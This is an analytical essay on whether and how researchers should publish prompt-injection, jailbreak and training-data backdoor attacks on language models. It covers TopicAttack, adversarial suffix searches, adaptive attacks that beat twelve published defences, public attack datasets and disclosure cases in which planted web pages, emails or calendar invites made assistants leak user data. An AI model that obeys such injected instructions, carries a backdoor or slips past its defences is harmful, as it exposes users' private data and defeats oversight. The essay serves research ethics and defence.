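### Risk from content and risk from method

Releasing attack data can create risk from content, which is the harm people can do with the released text as it stands, such as usable directions for making a weapon. It can also create risk from method, which is the harm people can do by combining a released technique with their own content. Harmless payloads remove most of the risk from content but hardly any of the risk from method.

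Either risk can occur without the other. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), which also argues that its material was already public, collects 1,554 prompts but offers no new way to make a model comply, so nearly all of its risk comes from the content. *TopicAttack* is risky almost entirely because of its method.

*TopicAttack* writes an attack as a function, Atk(*T*, *I*), which takes a harmless document *T* and an instruction *I* and returns the document with the instruction injected. Because the instruction is only an input, using an advertisement as *I* in the experiments makes the output harmless without changing the function.

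This matters because the attack also works with more harmful payloads. When Chen and colleagues tested it against GPT-4o without defences, it succeeded 100% of the time with the phishing, advertising and propaganda payloads, and 88% of the time when the payload told an agent to harm its user. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 100% and 79%. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in more than the payload, but an attacker who swapped a mild payload for a damaging one would keep most of the attack's effectiveness.

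The backdoor experiment is a cleaner test, because Chen and colleagues state that the instructions they planted in the training data were normal and harmless. The trained models still followed harmful instructions. They produced phishing links on command. They also revealed a password that the developer had instructed them to keep secret in 59% to 89% of attempts, even with one of the two strongest defences applied.

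The payload does have some effect on whether an attack succeeds. When Chen and colleagues gave the backdoored models a plainly harmful request, the one built on Qwen2 complied and the one built on Llama 3 refused. These were single examples, but they are consistent with the fact that developers train some models to refuse certain requests whoever makes them. An attack success rate measured with harmless payloads may therefore overstate how often forbidden ones would succeed. This is somewhat reassuring about jailbreaks but less so about injections, because an injection's payload need not ask for anything forbidden.

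It is also debatable how harmless the payloads were. The February 2025 instructions were "not harmful or poisonous" in that the links led nowhere, but the researchers chose phishing because criminals use it, and replacing a placeholder address with a real one takes seconds. In *TopicAttack*, Chen and colleagues wrote that the work involved no harmful or malicious content, although some of its test payloads told agents to move money or open a smart lock. Presumably they meant that no real money or lock was involved. If so, the claim is true of the experiment but doesn't cover what other people could do with the code.

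The phrase "unsafe data" is similarly ambiguous. The statements are mostly right if it means text that is harmful to read or act on. But it could also cover any example that works as an attack, whatever the example asks for. In that sense, an effective injection with a harmless payload is unsafe data, and the two attack papers produced a lot of it.

### Reused data and new code

The claim about reuse is accurate, since republishing a public dataset gives attackers little that they lacked. But it doesn't cover the new material in a release, and that material is why researchers publish papers.

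According to the README in a July 2026 copy of the *TopicAttack* repository, the release includes ready-made attack data for both chatbot test sets and a script for constructing more. *TopicAttack* justifies releasing the data and the script by stating that it used publicly available datasets, but only the underlying questions and documents were public beforehand, not the finished injections or the script.

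How much the new material adds depends on the target. In the *TopicAttack* experiments, the best of five older attacks already succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o with no defence, so the new attack's 100% was only a small improvement. When the developer repeated the user's request after the document, a common and simple defence, the best older attack succeeded 9.8% of the time and the new one 60.4%. Against Llama 3.1 with SecAlign, the best older attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the new one 90.7%. The slightly older Llama 3 with SecAlign resisted both the older attacks and the new one, which succeeded only 0.4% of the time.

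An attacker with an undefended target therefore gains almost nothing from the release, and the people most exposed are those who had taken precautions. It is hard to describe a rise from 4.2% to 90.7% as no new risk, even if the risk is worth taking. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the best current models.

The statement in *TopicAttack* also leaves out whether the researchers warned OpenAI, whose models they had attacked. The ACL's rule on 30 days' notice was in force by the time the paper appeared. They may have complied without mentioning it there, but researchers who treat data as the only source of risk have no reason to bring it up.

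Others had seen that code needed separate attention. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), written soon after the ACL adopted the ACM Code, raised the question of whether existing datasets should get "a free pass" or whether their makers should have to document them retrospectively. It also proposed a structured risk assessment for every release of code or models with an ACL paper, along with a plan for managing any risk. Such an assessment for *TopicAttack* would have had to discuss the script.

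### Defensive aims

The remaining premise is that the authors want to defend systems. There is no reason to doubt this, and the four defence papers probably will help to defend them. But attackers can also learn from defence papers.

In the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues tested an attack that relies on knowing exactly how an application formats its conversations. Without a defence, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on all three models, and four of the five existing defences still let through 84% or more. The researchers thought attackers were very unlikely to have this knowledge, and their own best defence cut the rate to between 2% and 17%. Publishing the finding was probably right, but it is still a finding about how to attack, even though the researchers' stated aim was defence.

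Releasing a defence can also weaken it. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues assumed that attackers would not know the label their system puts on the user's line, since someone who knew it could try to forge it. But they printed the label in the paper and linked to the code. They saw the problem and tested a version that picks a new label at random each time, which worked about as well. AEGIS raises a related concern, because anyone who can run an open detector can try injections against it in private until one gets past. Security engineers generally accept this risk because they expect a defence that depends on secrecy to fail eventually anyway.

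### When the defences fail

The backdoor paper is the hardest to reconcile with the statement. It aimed to explore "more vicious attacks" and concluded that its attacks did more harm than earlier ones. According to its ethics statement, the work contained no harmful content and posed no safety risks from unsafe data. That conclusion and the ethics statement can both be true only if the statement is about content alone.

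A supporter can fairly reply that the result warns people who rely on weak defences. Before this paper, a developer could read that SecAlign had stopped almost all familiar attacks and conclude that the problem was under control. Chen and colleagues showed that this conclusion does not hold if someone has tampered with the training data. They also reported which repairs do not work. Filters that look for unnatural text missed the altered examples. Blending in parts of a clean model and retraining cut the phishing rate to 0% for Llama 3, but in the advertising test the attack still succeeded about 50% of the time on that model and more than 90% of the time on the other two. A company that trains on data from strangers needs to know this, and criminals who found these weaknesses would be unlikely to report them.

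The difficulty of carrying out the attack also supports the reply. The code is useless against a finished product unless the attacker has already got enough altered examples into its training data. With 0.5% of the examples altered, the attack worked about as well as with 2%, but with 0.1% it succeeded only around 70% of the time, and one existing defence cut that to about 7%.

Attack research has also fed directly into defences. Chen and colleagues built their 2024 defence from published attacks, and it would not exist without them. They found that stronger attacks tended to produce stronger defences, with one exception.

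The reply justifies publishing the result, and may justify publishing the code, since developers need something to test a possible fix on. But a warning is valuable only if the danger is real, so anyone who defends the backdoor paper this way can no longer claim that its release adds no risk. They have to show instead that it helps defenders more than attackers.

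## The view that attacks should be published in full

Some researchers publish attacks even though they accept that this gives attackers some help, because they expect secrecy to do more harm. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) admitted that people could misuse their automated attacks but wrote that "not publishing these results would be more dangerous". They argued that without strong public tests, developers will deploy defences that only appear to work, and the weaknesses will stay hidden until real attackers exploit them.

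People who hold this view usually argue that attackers gain little from publication, because they already have similar attacks or could soon work them out. They usually also argue that nobody can tell whether a defence works without good attacks to test it on.

### Two publications from 2023

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection when most researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on mock applications of their own. In one of these, an email assistant received a malicious message, read the user's address book and forwarded the message to the people in it, as a computer worm would.

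"Not What You've Signed Up For", a 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection, has an appendix containing all the attack prompts the researchers developed. They also put their demonstrations on GitHub. They wanted other researchers to start on the problem urgently, because a decade of work on fooling machine-learning systems suggested that a clear-cut defence would be hard to find. They also wanted users to know about the risk while companies were rushing language models into their products. They told OpenAI and Microsoft about the attacks, although they thought it debatable whether this was an undiscovered vulnerability. They tested Bing Chat with files on their own computers and planted nothing on the public web.

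The researchers' prompts probably gave attackers very little help. Many had worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks required.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, had a harder decision to make because they had built software that searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The search needs access to a model's internals, which only open models provide, but the resulting strings often worked on commercial models too. The software made Vicuna, a small open model, comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers tried several strings on each of 388 other requests, GPT-3.5 complied with 86.6% of the requests, GPT-4 with nearly half and Claude 2 with almost none.

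Zou and colleagues decided to "disclose this research in full". They argued that the techniques were easy to implement, had appeared in similar forms before and "ultimately would be discoverable by any dedicated team". They also thought that releasing the attack would do little additional harm "for the time being", because handwritten jailbreaks already circulated widely. They therefore accepted some marginal risk, unlike those who claim that harmless test data adds none.

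They did hold a few things back. They released their code and test data, but they cut the most dangerous instructions from the model outputs they showed and wrote that they had avoided quoting complete attack strings. (The transcripts in their appendix nevertheless seem to include several complete ones.)

They also told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their printed examples to stop working as a result. Researchers can therefore publish attacks in full and still warn vendors first. People still disagree about how long to wait and what to do if no fix arrives.

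### What has happened since

Zou and colleagues forecast that the risks would grow as models began to act autonomously, and the consequences of an attack have since become more serious. In 2023 a successful jailbreak mostly produced text, but companies have since connected models to mailboxes, files and code. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues noted in *LLMail-Inject* (2025) that Microsoft had issued a formal vulnerability notice for its Copilot assistant over an injection that arrives by email. In 2026 Måløy demonstrated self-copying Word documents on Copilot, an attack closely related to the self-forwarding message that Greshake and colleagues tried in a mock application.

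The 2023 attack has become less effective. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to tune a string on Vicuna, then tried the string on four commercial models. It succeeded 30% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4% against Gemini 1.5, and never against GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 2. The method still works well on some older open models and remains useful to testers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used it to break a jailbreak defence 96% of the time.

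But the argument that publishing attacks adds little harm was explicitly temporary. Anyone who repeats it in 2026 needs new evidence, because old jailbreaks that are already public are a poor guide to how much harm a new attack could do through an agent with access to a bank account.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

A static test replays a fixed list of old attacks. In an adaptive test, the attackers study the defence and keep changing their attack until it succeeds or they run out of ideas. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an attacker knows how a system works, so they accept only adaptive tests as evidence that a defence works.

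Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or universities, applied this standard to 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. One program used the model's internal signals to decide which words to change. Another trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and a third had a language model repeatedly rewrite its most promising attempts. The researchers also held an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Contestants could see how the agent reasoned and acted after reading their text, then revise the text and try again.

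| How the defence works | Success rate of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% and 98% with two different attacks |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; Meta SecAlign: 96%; StruQ: every case tested |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
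| Relies on a check that attackers do not know about | MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design; Data Sentinel: every case tested |

Static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The contestants beat all 40 challenges they faced. On a subset that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the contestants, as a group, 100%. This comparison somewhat overstates the humans' advantage, since it compares hundreds of people with one program.

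These rates show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and they think a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors should not count as secure. That standard is sensible for a company protecting medical records. A small shop might reasonably accept a defence that stops only casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters have some value for this.

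The MELON result also gives a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from information about a defense. The search program reached 76% with no information about MELON and 95% with full access to the paper and the code. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but far too little to rely on.

This evidence shows that someone must test defences with strong attacks, but not that everyone needs to have them. People who favour restricted release would give the tools only to approved testers. Nasr and colleagues also stressed that they had invented no fundamentally new attack, and that existing ideas were enough when applied carefully. If so, the developers of the 12 defences could have found the weaknesses with what was already public, and they lacked effort or expertise more than access.

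A developer with three weeks before a deadline is more likely to test a defence against a strong attack if the attack has been published as working code. Developers also can't easily ignore a public demonstration that their kind of defence fails. But these are better reasons to release methods and code than to release lists of old prompts. Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with almost perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

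### Comparing one attack with another

Fixed lists are more useful for comparing results. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained that many jailbreak papers could not be reproduced because researchers withheld their prompts or code, or used commercial models that kept changing. Researchers also calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways. *JailbreakBench* provides a benchmark of 100 harmful behaviours, a standard scoring method, a leaderboard and a growing archive of attack prompts. It accepts every kind of jailbreak, and its makers hope the archive will provide a stable basis for comparison.

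Suppose one paper reports that its attack succeeds 80% of the time, counting every answer that was not a refusal, and another reports 60%, counting only answers that were actually harmful. Readers can't tell from these percentages which attack is stronger. If both teams release their prompts, a third team can run them on the same model and score the answers in the same way. It might find that the first attack succeeds 50% of the time when only harmful answers count, which would make it the weaker of the two.

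Scoring errors like this do happen. One of the attacking programs that Nasr and colleagues trained learned to score highly by repeating a phrase many times, which did not test the defence. They checked every successful attack by hand to rule out such tricks. Comparisons in published papers are often less careful. Xu and colleagues reran most of the rival attacks in their main comparison but copied the success rates for one, AdvPrompter, from its original paper.

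This argument is strongest for open models, which anyone can keep in their original form, because an archive of prompts is no help if the model has changed. It also doesn't require fully public release, since a researcher could get the prompts on request and rescore them. Chao and colleagues believed that their release would be "a net positive for the community". If they meant the research community, they left open whether it would also be good for people who might be attacked with the prompts.

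### Public collections of human-written attacks

Several teams have collected large numbers of attacks from volunteers and released them. For *Tensor Trust*, Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2024) made an online game about robbing banks. Each player wrote instructions telling a model to grant access only to someone who entered a secret code, and other players tried to get in without it. The researchers released 563,349 attacks, about half of them distinct, and 118,377 defences. They left out only a small number of entries that broke the game's rules.

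They built two benchmarks from part of this data. One has 775 pairs of attacks and defences that test whether a model can keep intruders out, and the other has 569 that test whether it can keep the code secret. Developers also learned useful lessons from the data, for example that labelling the defender's instructions as coming from the system and the attacker's text as coming from a user did little to protect GPT-3.5 Turbo.

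A winning attack in the game was harmless because it only made a model print two words. But Toyer and colleagues adapted some of the attacks to make commercial chatbots tell a joke they had refused to tell. With more effort, they got two commercial assistants to give instructions for making a bomb. They disclosed these examples before releasing the data. Good attacks spread quickly within the game because players could see what others had used against them and copied it.

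HackAPrompt, a contest held in 2023, had a similar aim. Players tried to make a model abandon its task and print a fixed phrase. Unlike Tensor Trust's players, they could see the defence they were attacking but could not submit defences of their own. Sander Schulhoff, the lead author of the HackAPrompt paper, later helped organise the contest for *The Attacker Moves Second*.

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a more realistic contest, *LLMail-Inject*, in two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025. Contestants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message its user had not requested. They knew in general terms which defences they faced. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, using 208,095 different prompts. In the first round, fewer than 1% of attempts got past every obstacle.

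The researchers released all the prompts, with labels showing which ones had worked and which defences had caught them. They also released the contest software and four of the defences. They could not release the remaining defence, a text filter that Microsoft uses in its products, so they published its verdicts on every attempt instead. Contestants knew beforehand that their entries would become public.

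A company can train or test its own detector on the roughly 29,000 prompts that made the assistant send the message, whether or not a defence detected them. When Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their detectors on the successful prompts from the first round, the Microsoft filter caught only 60% to 68% of them, depending on the version, while a language model simply told to look for injections caught 99.4%. In the second round, nobody got an attack past GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on.

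Attackers can also use published attack data. When the researchers replayed attacks from the contest on models that were not in it, 47% succeeded against GPT-5 mini and about 23% against GPT-5, which had let through at most 0.2% of attacks on other benchmarks for agents. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 sort the successful methods into 12 families and write 500 new attacks based on them. Without further refinement, 90 of these worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. The paper includes the full instructions for generating such attacks, so the release gives attackers a way to make new attacks as well as the existing ones.

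Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledged a "clear dual-use risk" but justified the release by its value for testing, training and further contests. Other organisers have been more cautious. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that one large contest on indirect injection did not release its data, and that another released only a subset that its organisers described as lower in quality. Ethics reviewers therefore have no settled norm to apply.

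Meta SecAlign is an open model trained to resist injection. Static attacks from an older benchmark succeeded against it 2% of the time, attacks from the public collection *LLMail-Inject* succeeded 32% of the time, and the adaptive search that Nasr and colleagues used succeeded 96% of the time. The tasks differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the human-written attacks in the public collection showed developers a weakness that the older benchmark had not revealed, without requiring them to build an adaptive attack of their own.

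### Two releases from 2026

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, studied prompt injection through code comments. Greshake and colleagues had tried something similar in 2023 and found that it often failed inside larger programs. Munir and colleagues gave ten open models 700 programming tasks in which a comment asked for something insecure. Between 77% and 92% of the resulting code had a serious weakness, compared with 2% to 5% on ordinary tasks. The researchers acknowledge that the comments cannot account for the whole difference, because the ordinary tasks offered fewer opportunities for security mistakes.

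They released the prompts, the models' answers and their scoring software under licences that let anyone reuse them. They conceded that this "does lower the barrier to reproducing the attack", but argued that the attack takes little specialised knowledge and that the benefit to defenders is greater. This is a good case for full publication. Anyone could write the attack, which is a plain request in a comment. But the measurements, such as the finding that the best single detector missed about 30% of the insecure code, would take a company real work to repeat.

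Their reason for not warning any vendor is less convincing. They argued that the behaviour was common to many open models rather than a flaw in one product. But the makers of the ten models are easy to identify and could use the results when training their next versions. Greshake and colleagues also found a flaw common to many models, and they told two companies.

*TAO-Attack* is a harder case. Xu and colleagues improved the 2023 search method to get harmful answers more often and in fewer steps. In one comparison on Llama 2, their version succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 68% for the best earlier method, and needed about half as many steps. At the speeds they report, each request would take roughly half an hour on a single processor instead of an hour. A string tuned on Vicuna succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo but no more than 8% against three newer commercial models.

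Xu and colleagues released all their code. In a three-sentence ethics statement, they affirmed the code of ethics of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, said they hoped the work would lead to better defences, and acknowledged dual use. They wrote that they had "taken care to present our findings responsibly", but they did not explain in the statement what this care involved or mention any warning to vendors.

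They could have made a better case by pointing out that the low success rates on newer models limit the damage the code can do, at least to users of those models. They could also have cited Nasr and colleagues' complaint that automated attacks were slow and expensive, since a faster attack would make adaptive testing more practical. But it also makes attacks on open models cheaper, and the people who run those models may have no protection other than the expense of an attack.

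### Would someone find it anyway?

Critics object that "someone would find it anyway" could excuse any release, including a working exploit for a product the vendor has not yet fixed. They are right about that phrase alone, but the underlying argument has limits because it depends on how soon someone would find the attack.

Suppose a method lets criminals break into 20 companies a month until vendors repair a flaw. If researchers keep it secret, criminals find it after 2 months and vendors repair the flaw after 12, which allows 200 break-ins. If researchers publish it, criminals start immediately but vendors finish the repair in 6 months, which allows 120 break-ins, 80 fewer. But if criminals would have needed 10 months to find the method themselves, secrecy would have allowed only 40 break-ins, and publication would have caused 80 more.

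If criminals would have found the method before the repair anyway, publication changes the number of break-ins by *r*(*T* − *D*), where *r* is the number of break-ins a month, *T* is how many months sooner criminals get the method, and *D* is how many months sooner the repair arrives. If the method is easy to rediscover, *T* is small, which limits the harm from publication. Publication reduces harm only if *D* is larger than *T*.

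For prompt injection, *D* is the difficult part, because nobody has a complete repair for the whole class of attack. Publishing a general method may bring partial defences sooner, and it is hard to estimate how much harm these would prevent. (Whether attackers actually use what researchers publish is a further question, and the calculation simply assumes that they do.)

*T* was probably very short for the attacks by Greshake and colleagues, whose first drafts often worked and who knew of users already leaving instructions for Bing Chat on their personal web pages. The claim by Zou and colleagues that any dedicated team could have found their method is more doubtful. In one of their tests, two earlier methods produced no exact matches and a third succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 88% for theirs. They also cited a paper from earlier that year in which Carlini, Nasr and others had been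 unable to build a reliable automatic attack. Carlini and Nasr then helped to build this one. So a few experts could find the method within months once they looked in the right place, which is a weaker claim than that any dedicated team could.

Researchers sometimes reach the same idea separately. The list of contributions in *The Attacker Moves Second* records that three of its authors independently suggested an approach similar to the one two others proposed. But all five worked at leading AI companies, so this is better evidence of what well-funded experts can find than of what ordinary criminals can.

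The case for publishing is also weaker if an attack is easy to rediscover, because defenders could find it themselves and would have less need of the paper. The best reply is that criminals who find an attack usually keep it to themselves, so without a published paper each defender would have to discover it separately.

Finally, an attack may be easy to rediscover even if the material released with it would be hard to reproduce. Someone else would surely have thought of hiding an instruction in an email, but few criminals could recruit 839 people to write 208,095 versions of it and record which ones worked. Abdelnabi and colleagues were therefore right to base their case for releasing the data on its value to defenders.

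## The view that vendors should be told first

Many security researchers think the company that can fix a flaw should be told about it before the public. This view allows researchers to publish everything later, as Zou and colleagues did. Its supporters disagree mainly about timing with those who would publish immediately.

Telling the vendor first can prevent a lot of harm if the vendor uses the extra time. In the earlier example, the flaw allowed 20 break-ins a month, and immediate publication led to a repair in 6 months and 120 break-ins. If researchers tell only the vendor and the repair takes just as long, criminals who find the flaw on their own after 2 months can use it for only 4 months, which allows 80 break-ins. But a vendor may work more slowly without public pressure, and if the repair takes more than 8 months, private reporting leads to more break-ins than immediate publication.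 Researchers who report privately usually set a deadline for this reason.

### From private report to publication

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual procedure for reporting privately. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, follows an international standard. For a researcher who has found an injection, the steps are roughly as follows.

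1. Private report. The researcher sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the attack and explains what damage it could do.

2. Confirmation. The vendor reproduces the attack and decides how urgent it is. An acknowledgement is not a confirmation. OpenAI acknowledged Preamble's 2022 report within 30 minutes, and the attack still worked four months later.

3. Agreed deadline. Both sides settle on a publication date and keep the flaw secret until then. Security researchers call this period an embargo.

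4. Fix. The vendor develops and tests a repair, and the researcher can check that it stops the attack.

5. Publication. The vendor, the researcher or both describe the flaw and the repair. Many flaws also get a CVE number, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw.

With ordinary software, once the vendor releases a fix, customers must install it, and those who are slow stay exposed after publication. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can fix it for everyone at once. Waiting for the fix is therefore more worthwhile with such a chatbot, because publishing afterwards exposes almost nobody.

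If the vendor doesn't reply, the researcher can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC may decline a case, for example because the flaw is minor. If it accepts, it tries to contact the vendor and normally plans to publish 45 days after its first attempt. If it hears nothing, it tries to warn companies that build on the product, sends the vendor a reminder and publishes. The researcher remains free to publish at any time.

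The 45-day deadline in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* applies whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC publishes sooner if criminals are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires difficult changes, such as a new technical standard. The ACL requires authors to wait 30 days, and Lent and colleagues, in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, advise notifying vendors 60 to 90 days before publication. Academics can often wait longer, because peer review takes months anyway and the main effect of waiting is a later preprint.

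### Reasons for waiting and for setting a deadline

The main reason for waiting to publish is that announcing a flaw without a remedy can help attackers more than users. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the aim as reducing attackers' advantage while the vendor works on the problem. CERT/CC also recommends avoiding surprise, since a vendor that learns of a flaw from the news has to respond in a hurry.

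Users can't repair an AI assistant, but they can disconnect it from their email once they know about the danger. If a researcher keeps quiet for a year, users stay connected to a product they might have switched off. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), whose disclosure duty CERT/CC quotes, takes this into account by counting defenders and downstream customers among the people to work with.

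A deadline also limits how long everyone has to hope that no criminal finds the same flaw, since an embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. In CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing*, the reasons for publishing early include evidence of active attacks and a vendor that fails to respond or denies the flaw. The reasons for holding back include a very severe flaw and a vendor that is making progress in good faith. CERT/CC also notes that vendors and researchers deal with each other repeatedly, so a company that treats one researcher badly may first learn of its next flaw from the press.

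### Four products, four outcomes

The procedure had very different outcomes in four disclosures from 2025 and 2026, all of which concerned indirect prompt injection that could expose a user's private information.

| Product | Private report | Publication | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (ZombieAgent) | 26 September 2025 | 8 January 2026 | OpenAI had fixed it 23 days earlier |
| Gemini with Google Calendar | Before publication | January 2026 | Google had addressed it |
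| Claude.ai | Before publication | 18 March 2026 | Anthropic had fixed one flaw of three |
| Grok | 3 June 2026 | 20 August 2026 | Researchers had reproduced it the day before |

ZombieAgent is the best example of the procedure working. Zvika Babo, at the security company Radware, found that planted instructions could make ChatGPT leak data from email accounts and other services connected to it. According to the timeline in Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Babo reported this through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for vendors. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days. It contacted OpenAI again in late October, after Babo asked for an update, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the report.

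The case also shows that the length of the deadline matters. If Babo had published after 45 days, the attack would have been public for 36 days before the fix, or for 51 days if Babo had published after the ACL's minimum of 30.

However, ZombieAgent was possible only because an earlier fix had been too narrow. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes ShadowLeak, an earlier attack that Babo and two colleagues found in ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by restricting how ChatGPT handled links, and Babo then found a way around the restriction. Disclosure therefore protected users from each published attack, but the fix for ShadowLeak did not protect them from ZombieAgent.

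The Gemini case was similar. Miggo Security found that a calendar invitation could make Gemini reveal a summary of someone's private meetings. SecurityWeek reported that Google confirmed the flaw and addressed it. But Google had already strengthened Gemini after another company, SafeBreach, reported an attack through calendar invitations in August 2025. According to Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026), Miggo's attack got past those defences, including a separate model that looks for malicious prompts, because its instructions seemed innocuous.

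*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes three flaws that the company Oasis Security found in Claude.ai. One let an attacker hide instructions in a prompt that the user was about to send, another let the attacker extract data, and the third made a malicious link look like an official one. Together they could expose a user's past conversations. When Oasis published, Anthropic had fixed only the first and was still working on the others. Oasis revised the page on 27 May without changing that description, but it may not have checked on the fixes again.

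Publishing at that point was defensible, because removing one part broke the whole attack. It still carried some risk, because Luz had explained the remaining route for getting data out, and anyone with another way to inject instructions might have been able to use it. When an attack depends on a chain of flaws, the vendor and the researcher should therefore ask whether each unrepaired part would be useful in other attacks.

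Telling the vendor first failed most clearly with Grok, xAI's assistant. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) reports that a web page could make Grok send out the user's name, rough location and chat history when the user asked for a summary. Adversa told xAI on 3 June, both directly and through xAI's bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. Adversa published after 78 days, explaining the method but withholding the working payloads.

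This was reasonable by CERT/CC's standards, since the vendor had stopped responding and the usual 45 days had passed. Publication gave Grok's users a reason to keep it away from unfamiliar web pages, and gave other companies advice on limiting what their agents can do. It also showed attackers where to look. CERT/CC advises researchers not to "tease", because a skilled person who knows that a feature has a flaw can often find the flaw. Withholding the payloads probably did more to stop casual attackers than skilled ones.

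Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quotes a researcher who had an earlier dispute of this kind with xAI. The researcher answered the company's questions about several flaws for weeks, then published the reports after xAI closed all of them as "Informational".

Four cases can't show how often disclosure succeeds. Security companies, which gain attention from dramatic findings, published all of them. The cases also leave out flaws that vendors repaired quietly and nobody wrote about. But a larger set of reports is not much more encouraging. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* reviews a series that Johann Rehberger published in 2025. Vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but Willison describes "an alarming number of cases" in which they had not done so within the 90 or 120 days Rehberger allowed.

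### What a vendor can and can't repair

Most of the successful repairs closed a particular path, such as a way to hide instructions or to send data out. Vendors can close such a path much as they would repair any other software, and then test the fix. It is harder for them to stop a model from following instructions in the text it processes. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares the usual response to putting up a barrier at a dangerous bend instead of banking the road.

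Closing a path can still help a great deal, because an attacker who takes control of an agent has a harder time stealing anything if the agent can't contact an outside server. Adversa argued that vendors could limit the Grok attack without changing the model, for example by requiring the user's approval before the agent contacts a new address.

Vendors can also reduce a model's tendency to obey injected instructions. In June 2026 Willison described a challenge in which 2,000 people sent emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded in 6,000 attempts. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would be below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But the result covers one assistant and one kind of task, and a more skilled attacker might have done better. A vendor that trains its models to resist injection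 could probably learn something from a private report even when it had no specific bug to fix.

It is hard to decide when the embargo on such a report should end. It can end once the vendor closes the path the attack uses, but if a fix only makes the model somewhat less likely to follow injected instructions, there is no clear date on which users are safe. CERT/CC's exception for difficult repairs seems to favour a long embargo for prompt injection, but waiting for a complete repair could mean never publishing. After 144 days, Microsoft still had no complete repair for Måløy's self-copying Word documents.

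### One attack, many vendors

Disclosure is simplest with one researcher and one vendor, but an injection that works on one assistant may work on others, and one company's repair doesn't protect other companies' customers. Six months after Radware published ZombieAgent, Ayush Paul's attack on Claude used a closely related route that Anthropic had not yet closed.

Telling every affected company can work. In 2026, researchers found that they could recover the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and told all three companies. According to Willison, the companies acknowledged the report, and the researchers could no longer carry out the attacks afterwards. The flaw involved how each company encrypted its models' reasoning, so their engineers had something specific to change.

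Telling vendors first becomes harder as the number of vendors grows. Suppose a researcher tells 12 vendors, and each has a 2% chance of leaking the information in any month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak within three months is 1 − 0.98^36, or about 52%, compared with about 6% for a single vendor. The vendors will also finish their fixes at different times. If the researcher publishes when the fastest vendor is ready, customers of the others are exposed, but waiting for the slowest lets that vendor set the timetable for everyone.

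FIRST issued guidance in 2020 on disclosing vulnerabilities that involve multiple parties. HackerOne's summary, *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, lists six practices, including limiting how many people the flaw exposes, responding quickly if the news gets out early and using a coordinator where appropriate. This is sound advice for prompt injection, but it leaves unclear which vendors count as affected when nearly all language models share the weakness.

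The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can release a better version but cannot change the copies people already have. The developer may not know who has those copies, and a small project may no longer have a maintainer. In such cases, a private report may reach nobody who can protect existing users. It could still help a developer who is training a successor, so researchers have a reason to send one but little reason to wait long for an answer.

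### Bargury's objection to private reporting

The security researcher Michael Bargury thinks vendors have applied the disclosure procedure to the wrong kind of problem. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Bargury (2025) starts from the claim that prompt injection "can't be fixed". If a vendor blocks one prompt, somebody will find another, often on the same day, so calling the first one fixed gives defenders a false sense of security. In his view, vendors that ask researchers to report every injection privately therefore keep the public from learning about a danger that remains.

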